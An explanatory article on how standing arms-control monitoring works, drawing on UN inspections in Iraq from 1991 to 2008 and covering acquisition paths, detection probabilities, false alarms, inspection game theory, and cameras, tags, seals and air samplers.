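# Standing monitoring after inspections end: how it works, its record, and whether it could detect covert large-scale computing

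## What is a standing monitoring regime, and how does it differ from an inspection?

A standing monitoring regime is a programme of continuing checks, with no fixed end date, on whether a state has started or resumed an activity it has given up or agreed to limit. It uses resident inspectors, cameras in factories, the state's own declarations and reports on its imports. The United Nations built an unusually extensive one in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from there.

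The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, renounce nuclear weapons, and hand over any material that could be used in them. A new Special Commission (UNSCOM) took charge of the chemical, biological and missile work, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons, took charge of the nuclear work. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and was to hand the weapons to UNSCOM within 45 days of the Council approving a plan.

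The UN Security Council also required Iraq never to acquire such weapons again, and it asked for plans to monitor Iraq's compliance. It gave the planners 120 days but set no end date for the monitoring. On 11 October 1991, in Resolution 715, the Council approved two plans, one for UNSCOM and one for the IAEA. The UN called the result ongoing monitoring and verification (OMV).

The plan was to disarm Iraq first and then monitor it. Many Council members and inspectors expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM. But Iraq's disclosures stayed incomplete, and disarmament and monitoring ran side by side for most of the decade.

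On 27 March 1996 the Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1051, which added a system for tracking Iraq's imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) records the vote. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. On 17 December 1999 the Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) records that four members abstained, including China, France and Russia. Resolution 1762 ended both mandates on 29 June 2007. Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008) gives 29 February 2008 as the date UNMOVIC closed.

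### Two questions, one set of tools

Early in 1999, with no inspectors in Iraq, the Council asked a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how the work might restart. The panel's report, in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999), distinguishes disarmament inspection from standing monitoring. In a disarmament inspection, inspectors assume that prohibited weapons or capabilities exist and must locate, account for and dispose of them. Standing monitoring is meant to establish that the state is not carrying out prohibited activity.

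Disarmament inspectors can work towards a known total. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had imported 819 missiles of prohibited range, and it could account for 817 of them. Inspectors call this comparison a material balance, and that part of their job ends when the two figures agree. Monitoring has no total to reach. A year without findings is evidence only about that year, so monitors have to repeat the checks the next year.

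Disarmament inspections and monitoring share tools because the same physical traces can reveal both past and current activity. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, can produce animal vaccine or a biological weapon. A disarmament inspector samples it to learn what the plant made before the war, and a monitor takes the same sample to learn what the plant made last month. The Amorim panel listed the shared methods as visits without notice, sampling, aerial surveillance, documents, interviews and installed equipment. The IAEA had always used essentially the same procedures for both tasks, while UNSCOM had kept them separate so that its monitoring could be as unintrusive as possible. The panel attributed that separation to a management decision and found no technical obstacle to combining the two. The Council then combined them in Resolution 1284.

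Monitoring is weaker when questions about a state's disarmament remain unanswered, because monitors who do not know what the state once had cannot be sure they are watching the right things. By early 1999 UNSCOM was preparing for the possibility that it would have to monitor Iraq while Iraq still held prohibited materials. The panel concluded that the more of these questions remain open, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be.

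### The parts of a regime

Monitoring starts from the declaration, the monitored state's own statement of its sites, equipment and activities. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months. They covered much of ordinary industry, because most of the equipment, material and technology a weapons programme needs is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and prohibited uses. UNSCOM called these "dual-purpose items" (United Nations, 1994). An undeclared site is a place where relevant activity goes on but which the state has left out of its declaration. Finding such sites is much harder than watching the known ones.

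Monitors then turn the declaration into a baseline, the verified inventory against which they measure later changes. UNSCOM's missile experts completed the last of 32 baseline inspections in May 1994 and wrote a protocol for the future monitoring of each site. A baseline has to include know-how as well as machines. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) gives UNSCOM's reasoning, which was that monitoring inside Iraq should concentrate on techniques Iraq had already mastered, while monitoring at the border should concentrate on things it had not mastered and would have to buy. For example, Iraq denied having experimented with UDMH, a liquid fuel that improves the performance of rocket engines, but UNSCOM had information to the contrary. If Iraq had learned to design engines for UDMH, UNSCOM would have had to change its missile monitoring.

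Resident inspectors live in the country and visit sites routinely. In Iraq they worked from a monitoring centre in Baghdad, and the first resident missile team started in August 1994. Much of their work is keeping records of each item on the inventory until the state has used it up, disposed of it or worn it out.

Unattended instruments monitor sites between inspectors' visits. UNSCOM, for example, installed 41 cameras at 15 missile-related sites and tagged 182 pieces of equipment. Such devices maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored items are and what their owner has done with them. If the record has a gap, inspectors may have to count everything again, even if nothing happened during it.

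Import notification covers items the state cannot make for itself. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051* (1996) required both Iraq and its suppliers to report planned sales of listed items. The Council wanted timely information and left licensing to the existing authorities.

Overhead imagery, from aircraft or satellites, can cover undeclared sites. The Amorim panel rated it a very powerful source of leads, but not a substitute for a visit. The panel also saw advantages in the UN and the IAEA being able to draw their own conclusions from the images. UNSCOM flew over Iraq under rights granted by the Security Council. National technical means, by contrast, are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection, which it uses without the monitored party's consent. An international body that depends on them gets only the information that the states owning them choose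 to share.

The last component is a body that judges the findings, such as whether a missing pump is a clerical error or a warning, and reports them. In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA made the technical assessment and reported to the Security Council, which decided how to respond. UNSCOM's small headquarters staff both ran the inspections and assessed the results, and after 1994 they had little time for analysis. UNMOVIC therefore set up a separate analysis division, but it competed with the division running inspections for the same few experienced people. Keeping such a body independent is a larger problem than deciding how to organise it.

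UNSCOM hoped that these parts would together form the most comprehensive monitoring system in arms control up to then. It did not think any one of them would be enough on its own.

### Detecting, deterring and reassuring

People ask a monitoring regime to do three things, and often talk as if they were one.

Detection is the most familiar of them. The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* calls verification effective if it can detect a militarily significant violation in time. "In time" means early enough for other states to respond. Detection probability is the chance of detecting a violation of a given size within a given time. A regime that would almost surely find a missile factory within a year might have a poor chance of finding a single laboratory within a month.

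Deterrence depends on how likely the monitored government thinks it is to be caught and what it thinks would follow. UNMOVIC observed in Iraq that the mere presence of strict on-site inspection could discourage prohibited work. Even a camera that records nothing may deter if nobody at the factory knows it isn't recording, whereas a sensor kept secret will not, however good it is. Near-certain detection also deters little if the government expects the Security Council to do nothing.

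Monitoring also has to reassure neighbours, rivals and anyone else who might arm themselves, or attack, out of suspicion. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records the routine form of this reassurance. As the Council closed the Iraq file, the IAEA's representative hoped that the agency would one day be able to assure the world that Iraq had not diverted its declared nuclear material and had no undeclared material or activities. An honest government has much to gain from such a statement. Under Resolution 1284, the Council intended to suspend sanctions on Iraq once UNMOVIC and the IAEA had reported 120 days of full cooperation. But reassurance requires outsiders to trust the monitors, and even a technically excellent body will not reassure those who regard it as a front for one government.

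The three aims also make any regime's record hard to interpret. If monitors find nothing for five years, they may have deterred a government that would otherwise have cheated, they may have missed its cheating, or it may never have wanted to cheat. Which of these happened cannot be determined from the monitors' own reports, and finding out usually takes captured documents, defectors or a change of government.

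### Why no regime can prove a negative

Failing to find hidden warheads proves much less than finding one, because there might be one in a building that inspectors haven't searched. The Amorim panel accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to show that easily hidden items are absent from a whole country. Both UNSCOM and the IAEA worked on the assumption that complete verification might be impossible.

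A little arithmetic shows what inspection can do instead. Let *p* be the probability that an observer gives to a hidden programme before monitoring starts, and *d* the probability that monitors would detect such a programme within a year if it existed. Leave false alarms aside. After a year without findings, the observer should put the probability at

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a covert programme exists, and the monitoring regime would catch such a programme nine times in ten. A year in which monitoring finds nothing lowers that suspicion to about 2.4 per cent. A warier observer who starts at 60 per cent and reads the same reports ends at about 13 per cent. Better monitoring would lower both figures, but only a regime that never misses would bring them to zero.

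So two governments can agree on every technical finding and still disagree about whether to be satisfied. The panel left that decision to politicians, writing that how much uncertainty is acceptable "is a policy judgement". This happened in the Council's last debate on Iraq, in 2007. Demetrius Perricos, then acting head of UNMOVIC, told members that they had to decide whether to accept a "residue of uncertainty". France thought the remaining uncertainty was low and voted to close the file. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never formally certified that it should be closed.

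How much doubt a government can accept also depends on the weapon, and a margin of error that is tolerable for missiles may be far too wide for biological weapons. Two missing missiles out of 819 have little military importance. The panel was more worried about biological weapons, which Iraq could have made quickly and in volume with simple dual-use equipment.

A state's conduct also affects how suspicious inspectors are at the start. UNMOVIC contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past programmes and invited inspectors in. Inspectors accepted their declarations without incident. Iraq had concealed its biological programme until 1995, and after that inspectors increasingly expected it to prove that it had nothing left, which UNMOVIC thought nearly impossible for any country.

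### Imposed, negotiated and routine regimes

The UN Security Council imposed monitoring on Iraq after the country's defeat. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states without their consent and to back its decisions with sanctions or force. Inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time, and Iraq was liable for the cost. In the Council's debate on Resolution 715, one speaker attacked the monitoring plan as "a new type of occupation" by remote control. UNMOVIC itself doubted that such powers would serve as a model for later inspections. The powers also depended on the Council's permanent members staying united, and Iraq learned to exploit their differences.

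Rivals of comparable strength have to negotiate access, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Each side was both inspector and inspected, so it had to grant any right of entry it demanded. That tends to produce narrower and more precisely drafted access than the Security Council gave UNSCOM, and each side keeps its own satellites and interception as a second source of information.

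The third kind is routine. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that applies whether or not anyone suspects them. UNMOVIC thought it was always better to set up inspections cooperatively like this, without the threat of military action, but added that even these inspections need political and economic pressure behind them.

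Monitoring tools such as cameras and tags can move from one kind of regime to another with little change, but rights of access are much harder to transfer. UNSCOM had the right to enter any building in Iraq because Iraq had lost a war. A state that has not lost a war would have to agree to such access.

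## How is a monitoring system designed to catch evasion?

Inspectors can enter only a small fraction of the buildings in a country, so a monitoring system depends on choosing well where to look. Its designers map the routes a state could take to the prohibited result and look for steps that every route requires and that are hard to hide. They then record what exists at the places where those steps could happen, write instructions for watching each place, and revise the plan as they learn more.

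### Mapping the routes

The IAEA calls this mapping acquisition path analysis. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a path as a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain enough nuclear material, in metal form, for one weapon. In the glossary's example, a state takes spent fuel from its declared stock, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Analysts consider what is technically plausible for the state, without judging whether its government wants a weapon.

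Each step in the example needs a different check. Counting the fuel could reveal the theft and inspecting the plant could reveal the extraction, but no check at a declared site would reveal the last step. The IAEA used to concentrate on declared material at declared sites. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states, it began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It now writes a separate plan for each state.

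A map of routes needs to include the ones that experts consider obsolete. Before the 1991 war, Iraq enriched uranium with calutrons, large electromagnets that separate atoms by weight, a method from the 1940s. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), an account by a former UNSCOM inspector, reports that hardly any American photo-interpreters knew the method. They had seen the magnets in images as large saucer-shaped objects but could not explain them. Inspectors learned what the objects were from a human source in June 1991.

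Designers then look for chokepoints, steps that all or most of the routes need. In Iraq, the inspectors assessed what the country could make for itself, including fermenters, to find out which steps would hold up a revived programme. But a violator may be able to hide a step it cannot avoid. The calutron plant at Tarmiya needed a great deal of electricity, but photo-interpreters saw neither a power supply nor a security fence. Iraq had run an underground cable to the plant from a substation several kilometres away and had built it inside a large military zone, so the plant needed no fence of its own.

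The strength of the whole system depends on its worst-covered route. If monitors have independent chances *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on of detecting each step, their chance of catching a violator somewhere on the route is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃)…

Suppose one route to a violation has three steps, which monitors would detect with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The chance of catching a violator on that route is 72 per cent. A second route has two steps, with probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent, which gives a chance of only 28 per cent. A government that understands the system will take the second route, so money spent on improving coverage of the first is wasted until violators are as likely to be caught on the second.

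Under UNSCOM's concept of operations, set out in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), monitors were to watch inside Iraq for techniques the country had mastered and at the border for those it lacked. Import checks may never reveal a mastered technique, because a state can repeat it in a closed workshop without ordering anything from abroad. To acquire a technique it lacks, a state has to bring in equipment or expertise, so monitors can focus on the purchase.

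Iraq's missile programme contained both cases. While trying to copy the Scud missile, Iraq had gained expertise in engines, propellants and airframes and had bought high-precision machine tools. UNSCOM therefore monitored precision engineering works as well as missile plants. Iraq had also begun a two-stage missile called the BADR 2000 and built factories for its first stage. But UNSCOM believed that Iraq had not acquired the technology for the missile's guidance system or launchers, so under the rule these were items to look for at the border. The rule's weakness is that monitors must know what the state has mastered. They would miss a technique learned in secret, because they would not be watching for it inside the country and the state would no longer need to import it.

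### From a baseline to a working system

After each baseline inspection, UNSCOM wrote a protocol that recorded what later teams would need to know about the site and recommended how closely to watch each critical machine or process. IAEA planners also decide how closely to watch, by setting how often to do a check (frequency) and how much to examine each time (intensity).

The missile protocols were difficult to write because the Security Council allowed Iraq to make missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres, so inspectors could not treat production itself as a violation. UNSCOM examined each stage of lawful production for points at which a factory could make parts for a longer-range missile or divert parts to one.

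UNSCOM regarded testing as part of the design. A trial period let inspectors and Iraqi officials practise their tasks, and let UNSCOM measure how well each element worked alone and in combination. For example, it tested the cameras at missile sites in August 1994 and put them into operation in September. After that, it intended to keep reassessing the system as Iraqi industry developed and new facts emerged about the old weapons programmes.

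The system worked best with full declarations, but UNSCOM designed it to work with poor ones too. UNSCOM had learned from experience that inspectors could use their rights of access to obtain information Iraq had left out. However, its baseline was less complete than it knew. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) records that in August 1995 Iraq released documents showing it had misled UNSCOM for years.

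### The arithmetic of visits and samples

Let *p* be the chance that a single visit reveals a violation. If visits are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An invented country has 60 candidate sites, one of which is violating an agreement. Inspectors choose a site at random for each visit and have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the violation if they visit the right one. The chance that a single visit detects the violation, *p*, is 0.8 divided by 60, or about 1.3 per cent. Twelve visits a year give a detection probability of about 15 per cent, and 350 visits give about 99 per cent. If the violating site is not on the list of 60, *p* is zero and no number of visits will find it.

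Better information about where to look can help more than extra visits. If a tip cuts the list from 60 sites to six, the same twelve visits have an 82 per cent chance of success instead of 15 per cent. Tucker draws this lesson from Iraq, where inspectors had the right to go anywhere but needed intelligence to know where to go.

Inspectors also do better if they visit every site once before returning to any. With 60 sites, one visit to each has an 80 per cent chance of success. Sixty visits to sites drawn at random have about a 55 per cent chance, because inspectors see some sites several times and others never. The drawback of visiting each site once is that managers who know the practice can rule out another visit until the next round begins.

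The formula assumes that each visit is an independent chance to detect evasion, which is often untrue. When inspectors share a mistaken belief, ten visits are little more likely to detect evasion than one. Many UNSCOM inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have made biological weapons at its Al Hakam plant, because the plant lacked the containment that would have protected its workers. Iraq later admitted making thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there.

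Checking an inventory requires a slightly different formula. Suppose that a store holds *N* containers, that the state has emptied *r* of them or replaced them with dummies, and that inspectors test *n* containers chosen at random. If the test always exposes a dummy, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − [(*N* − *n*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × …

with *r* factors after the minus sign, one for each dummy that has to escape the sample. For a large store this is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ʳ.

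If a state wants to take 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store of 300 containers holding 2 kilograms each, it must empty four of them. Inspectors would need to test 131 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, but only 17 to have a 20 per cent chance. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90 and 20 per cent as its "high" and "low" detection levels for sampling plans. If each container held half a kilogram, the state would have to empty 16, and inspectors would need to test only about 40 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

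A careful thief might instead take a little from every container. Inspectors who only looked for empty containers or dummies would miss this, so they have to measure the contents and compare the totals with the accounts. IAEA planners assume that a diverter will also try to conceal the diversion, for instance by falsifying records or borrowing material from another plant for an inspection. Inspecting both plants at the same time would expose the borrowing.

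### How much, and how soon

The IAEA sets figures for the size of violation that inspectors should be able to detect and the time they have to detect it. The size is based on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time is based on the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

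| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

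Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. The conversion times assume that a state has already built and tested its secret workshops and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, so that it lacks only the material. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

In 2001 the IAEA's principle was that the time inspectors have to detect a diversion of nuclear material (detection time) should roughly match the time a state needs to turn that material into weapon parts (conversion time). But a well-prepared state could turn metal into weapon parts in ten days, while inspectors could take a month to notice and still meet their goal. The IAEA accepted longer detection times where it had already concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Its 2022 glossary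 defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step on a particular path toward a weapon, which lets planners vary it with the state's abilities.

Even a match between detection time and conversion time would leave no room for other governments to act. The condition that a monitoring system has to meet is

time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs.

In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) build a limit of this kind into a mathematical model of inspection. They call it the critical time, the longest that illegal activity can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose.

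Under this condition, inspectors in the country with 60 sites would have two months if the violator needs six months and other governments would take four to agree on a response and carry it out. At a rate of 350 visits a year, they would make about 58 visits in that time, which lowers their chance of success to 54 per cent, from 99 per cent over a full year.

More visits would help, and so would a faster response, for example if governments agreed in advance on what they would do. An agreement can also lengthen the time a violator needs. A state required to keep its uranium at low enrichment has months of extra work to do before it has a weapon. Similarly, if a prohibited computation takes weeks or months to run, monitors must detect it and governments must respond before it finishes.

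### False alarms

Monitoring systems also raise alarms about states that have done nothing wrong. Suppose that an observer sees a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that the system raises an alarm for 80 per cent of cheating states and 5 per cent of honest ones. In 1,000 such cases, 50 states would be cheating and 40 of them would set off an alarm, as would about 48 of the 950 honest states. An alarm should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance of cheating from 5 per cent to about 46 per cent, and the absence of an alarm should lower it to about 1 per cent.

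A government that made an accusation based on one such alarm would be wrong more often than right. Monitoring more sites produces more false alarms. If each of 60 honest sites has a 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm in a year, monitors should expect about three a year, and the chance of a year without any is less than 5 per cent.

Monitors can reduce false alarms by making their tests less sensitive, but then they miss more violations. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the agency usually set the false-alarm probability of its accounting tests at 5 per cent or less to limit the number of discrepancies staff had to investigate. The better remedy is to check again after an alarm. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the probability that cheating has occurred from 46 per cent after the first alarm to about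 93 per cent.

When IAEA inspectors find a discrepancy, such as a mismatch between a plant's records and the state's reports, they generally first look for an innocent explanation. If they cannot find one, they may have to conclude that declared material is missing.

### Why similar sensors add little

The gain from a second check depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. Two sensors that each catch 80 per cent of violations, and fail independently, catch 96 per cent together. If the violator has a trick that defeats both sensors in 15 per cent of cases, and the sensors' other failures are independent, the pair catches only about 85 per cent, even though each sensor alone still catches 80 per cent. Adding more sensors with the same weakness could never raise the total above 85 per cent.

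Advance warning weakened inspections in Iraq. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and placed an informer among their interpreters. An unannounced visit combines several methods, but managers who know the date can clean the building, remove the files and coach the staff before the team arrives. Tucker reports that inspectors reached suspect sites after 1992 and found them swept clean, and he attributes the shortage of finds partly to Iraqi surveillance.

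Satellite images and visits make a better pair, because a leak from a hotel room does not affect a satellite, and inspectors on site can usually recognize a decoy that looks real from above. In July 1991 the United States told UNSCOM that satellite images appeared to show undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base. UNSCOM sent a team within 48 hours, which found that the missiles were decoys.

### The inspection game

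The calculations for the 60 sites treated the violator as passive. A real government watches the inspectors and chooses when to cheat. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent will do, can account for this. An early example is Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the research institute RAND. The paper models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

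von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates and extends Dresher's game. The inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. In the simplest version the violator wants to violate once and can count the visits as they happen. A visit in the same period as the violation always catches it.

The smallest case has two months and one visit. The violator gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 from a detected one, and gets 0 for complying. The inspector's gains are the violator's losses. If the inspector always visits in the same month, the violator will violate in the other. The inspector therefore has to choose the month at random, and the best strategy is to visit in the first month with a probability of one third.

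Even odds of visiting in the first month would be worse for the inspector. The violator could wait, and half of the time the inspector would already have used the visit, leaving the second month without an inspection. The violator's expected gain would be one half. If the inspector visits in the first month with a probability of one third, the violator's expected gain is one third whether it violates at once or waits to see, and it cannot do better. An unused visit still restrains the violator, so the inspector should tend to hold it back.

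For *k* visits over *t* periods, with a penalty *b* times as large as the gain from success, the probability of a visit in the first period is

*s*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1) / *s*(*t*, *k*),

where *s*(*t*, *k*) is the sum of C(*t*, *i*) × *b*ᵏ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *k*, and C(*t*, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* things from *t*. With three visits in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain, the result is 67/299, or about 22 per cent. A violator that acts in the first month therefore runs a 22 per cent risk. If it knew the dates in advance it would run no risk at all.

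A risk of 22 per cent may be enough to deter. Let *G* be what a government would gain from an undetected violation and *L* what it would lose if caught. Violating is worse than complying when

*P* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A detection probability above 10 per cent is enough to deter a government if the loss is nine times the gain, but it must exceed 50 per cent if the two are equal. The twelve visits a year in the 60-site example, which had a 15 per cent chance of detection, would deter a government that expected to lose more than about six times what it could gain. Monitoring can also reduce the gain, *G*, because concealment is expensive. At Tarmiya, for example, Iraq spent millions of dollars on a system that recovered enriched uranium from used calutron parts, and it also filtered the plant's emissions three times.

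A fixed quota of visits weakens deterrence, because a violator that can count visits can wait until the last one has passed. Inspectors who can always make one more visit do not have this problem. Under a fixed quota, heavier penalties reduce the violator's expected gain but never remove it. With three visits in twelve months, von Stengel's formula puts that gain at about 55 per cent of the prize when the penalty equals the prize, and still about 5 per cent when the penalty is ten times the prize.

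Inspectors can also gain by announcing their lottery, though not its results. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that it is a natural fit for inspection. Without a commitment, an inspector who felt sure a state was complying would prefer to save the visit, and the state could exploit that. In von Stengel's model, a state facing a binding lottery complies as long as any visits remain. A monitoring body whose rules oblige it to keep making random visits is well placed to make such a commitment.

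### Rational violators and certain penalties

The simplest inspection games treat the inspector and the state as pure opponents. Avenhaus and Canty question this in *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of their book on verification. They point out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that in practice the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases. Game theorists have since extended the models to include shared interests and imperfect detection. It is harder to know whether real governments weigh *P*, *G* and *L* at all.

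A government that does weigh them may still misjudge *P*. Tucker thought Iraq's early success in deceiving inspectors had made its officials overconfident, so they failed to prepare convincing cover stories. Overconfidence makes a government harder to deter, but it may also lead to mistakes like these that help inspectors catch it.

Iraq also continued prohibited activities while UNSCOM was monitoring it, according to the United Nations letter of 1999. This could count against the assumption that violators are rational. But Iraq may have reasonably judged that detection was unlikely, since UNSCOM was then accepting many of its declarations at face value, or it may have valued the weapons more than relief from sanctions. A large enough *G* can explain any violation after the fact, so the theory is hard to refute unless someone can measure *G* and *L* independently. The IAEA makes a weaker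 claim, calling deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expecting only that better detection will increase it.

The assumption that a penalty always follows detection is easier to test, and it is often false. Let *q* be the probability that other governments punish a violation once monitors have reported it, and suppose that an unpunished violator keeps what it has gained. The condition for deterrence becomes

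*P* > *G* / [*q*(*G* + *L*)].

Suppose again that the loss from being punished is nine times the gain from a violation. If governments punish every reported violation, the probability of detection must exceed 10 per cent to deter violations. If they punish only one in four, it must exceed 40 per cent. If they punish one in ten or fewer, even certain detection does not deter violations.

There are good reasons to doubt that *q* is close to 1. Writing in 1985 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass saw a very wide gap between the technical ability to verify agreements and the political will to use it. He noted that political progress, unlike the solution to a technical problem, can reverse almost overnight. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, had said that monitoring in Iraq might have to last another 20 years, and Tucker doubted in 1996 that governments would keep paying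 for it once they had lifted sanctions. In the example above, raising *q*, the chance of punishment, from one in four to one in two would cut the detection probability that monitors need from 40 per cent to 20.

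## What can cameras, seals and factory-gate checks show?

The detection probabilities in these calculations depend on what instruments record and what analysts can infer from it. Camera footage may show that a machine ran all night but not what it made. UNSCOM's monitoring network in Iraq is a well-documented case because the commission described it in April 1995, when most of it had just started working, and again in January 1999, after the inspectors had left.

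| Area | Cameras | Automatic air samplers | Tagged equipment, January 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 41 at 15 sites (1994), 74 at 15 sites (1999) | None | 38 dual-use items, besides Iraq's declared missiles |
| Chemical | 30 at 6 sites (1995), 30 at 7 sites (1999) | 15 at 8 sites (1995), 23 at 15 sites (1999) | 833 items |
| Biological | 24 at 5 sites (1995) | None | 1,334 items |

### Cameras

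UNSCOM filmed only selected stages of production in Iraq's missile factories. According to the United Nations letter of 1999, it chose about 50 "check points", stages that a critical missile component had to pass through, and kept most of them under continuous camera surveillance. One such component was the combustion chamber of a liquid-fuelled engine, so UNSCOM watched the flow-forming machines that shaped its sections. For solid-fuelled missiles, it watched the chambers in which workers cast the propellant. Other cameras covered gyroscope balancing, final assembly and engine test stands.

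Filming a check point lets inspectors count what a factory makes. In an invented example, each missile needs one combustion chamber, and the tapes show a factory making 30 chambers. If Iraq can show inspectors only 24, in missiles or in storage, six are missing. The factory may have scrapped them or sent them to an undeclared workshop, and inspectors have to visit to find out.

A camera at a test stand records declared engine tests and would reveal any undeclared test there, but the pictures do not show a missile's range. Iraq gave the range of its new Samoud missile as 149 kilometres, just under the limit, so from late 1997 UNSCOM used precision scales and gauges to weigh sections of the missile and measure how much propellant it held. UNSCOM also wanted to track test flights with its own equipment, and surveyed Iraq for that purpose in December 1998.

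Cameras were less useful outside the missile programme. At chemical plants they showed whether anyone had rearranged selected equipment or put it to a new use. In biology UNSCOM considered them a secondary tool, because film of a working fermenter does not show what is growing inside. The 16 cameras UNSCOM installed at Al Hakam had this limitation.

Crude tampering, such as covering the lens or cutting a cable, leaves a dark or missing picture, although a power cut can look the same. Sealing the camera's housing and numbering or electronically signing each image can expose subtler tampering. In Iraq, radio links carried pictures from many sites to the monitoring centre in Baghdad, where inspectors could check a suspicious image almost at once. The cameras also recorded time-lapse tapes, which can miss an action shorter than the interval between frames. A motion sensor that triggers the camera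 avoids this problem, as long as the sensor works.

### Tags and seals

A tag gives an object an identity that is hard to copy or transfer, so an inspector can confirm that a machine is the one a colleague recorded last year. A seal is a closure that nobody should be able to open and restore without leaving a trace. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can assume that the contents have not changed and skip recounting them. Ordinary tags and seals reveal interference only when someone examines them, which is why UNSCOM was considering electronic seals that it could read from a distance.

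UNSCOM labelled biological equipment with bar-coded, tamper-indicating tags and recorded each item's location, origin and history. Tags on chemical equipment were useful because Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving a tagged item and say what it would use the item for. UNSCOM accepted most of these proposals but rejected several because the new arrangement could have made prohibited products without even minor changes.

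UNSCOM also tagged Iraq's operational missiles, so that nobody could extend a missile's range without disturbing its tag. Under an agreement with Iraq, it visited up to three times a year and checked up to 10 per cent of the tagged missiles each time. It gave Iraq the list of missiles ten days ahead, and Iraq chose where to present them. That much warning would ruin a workshop search, but it does much less harm to a tag check because a broken tag cannot be repaired.

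The checks were slow. At 30 per cent a year, inspectors needed more than three years to examine every missile once. UNSCOM estimated that it might take up to three years to discover modifications to a small number of missiles. If it drew each sample at random from the whole force, a single modified missile would have had about a 39 per cent chance of escaping all nine checks in three years. UNSCOM found no prohibited modification of a tagged missile.

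Tags give no information about untagged objects. In 1994 UNSCOM left Iraq's SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles untagged because of Iraq's security concerns, although Iraq had tried before 1991 to convert such missiles to hit ground targets. After August 1995 Iraq admitted that it had secretly resumed those conversions following the ceasefire. UNSCOM tagged the SA-2s in 1996.

### Samplers and radiation monitors

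Air samplers collect traces of the chemicals a plant is making. UNSCOM's samplers ran unattended at chemical plants. Inspectors replaced their magazines every four weeks and analysed the contents at a laboratory in Baghdad, which could detect some substances at a few parts per billion. An unexpected compound in the air of a pesticide plant might show that the plant had begun making an ingredient of nerve gas. But the evidence could be a month old by the time a chemist examined it, and a sampler would miss any chemical that did not reach it through the air. UNSCOM always installed a camera with each chemical sensor to detect tampering.

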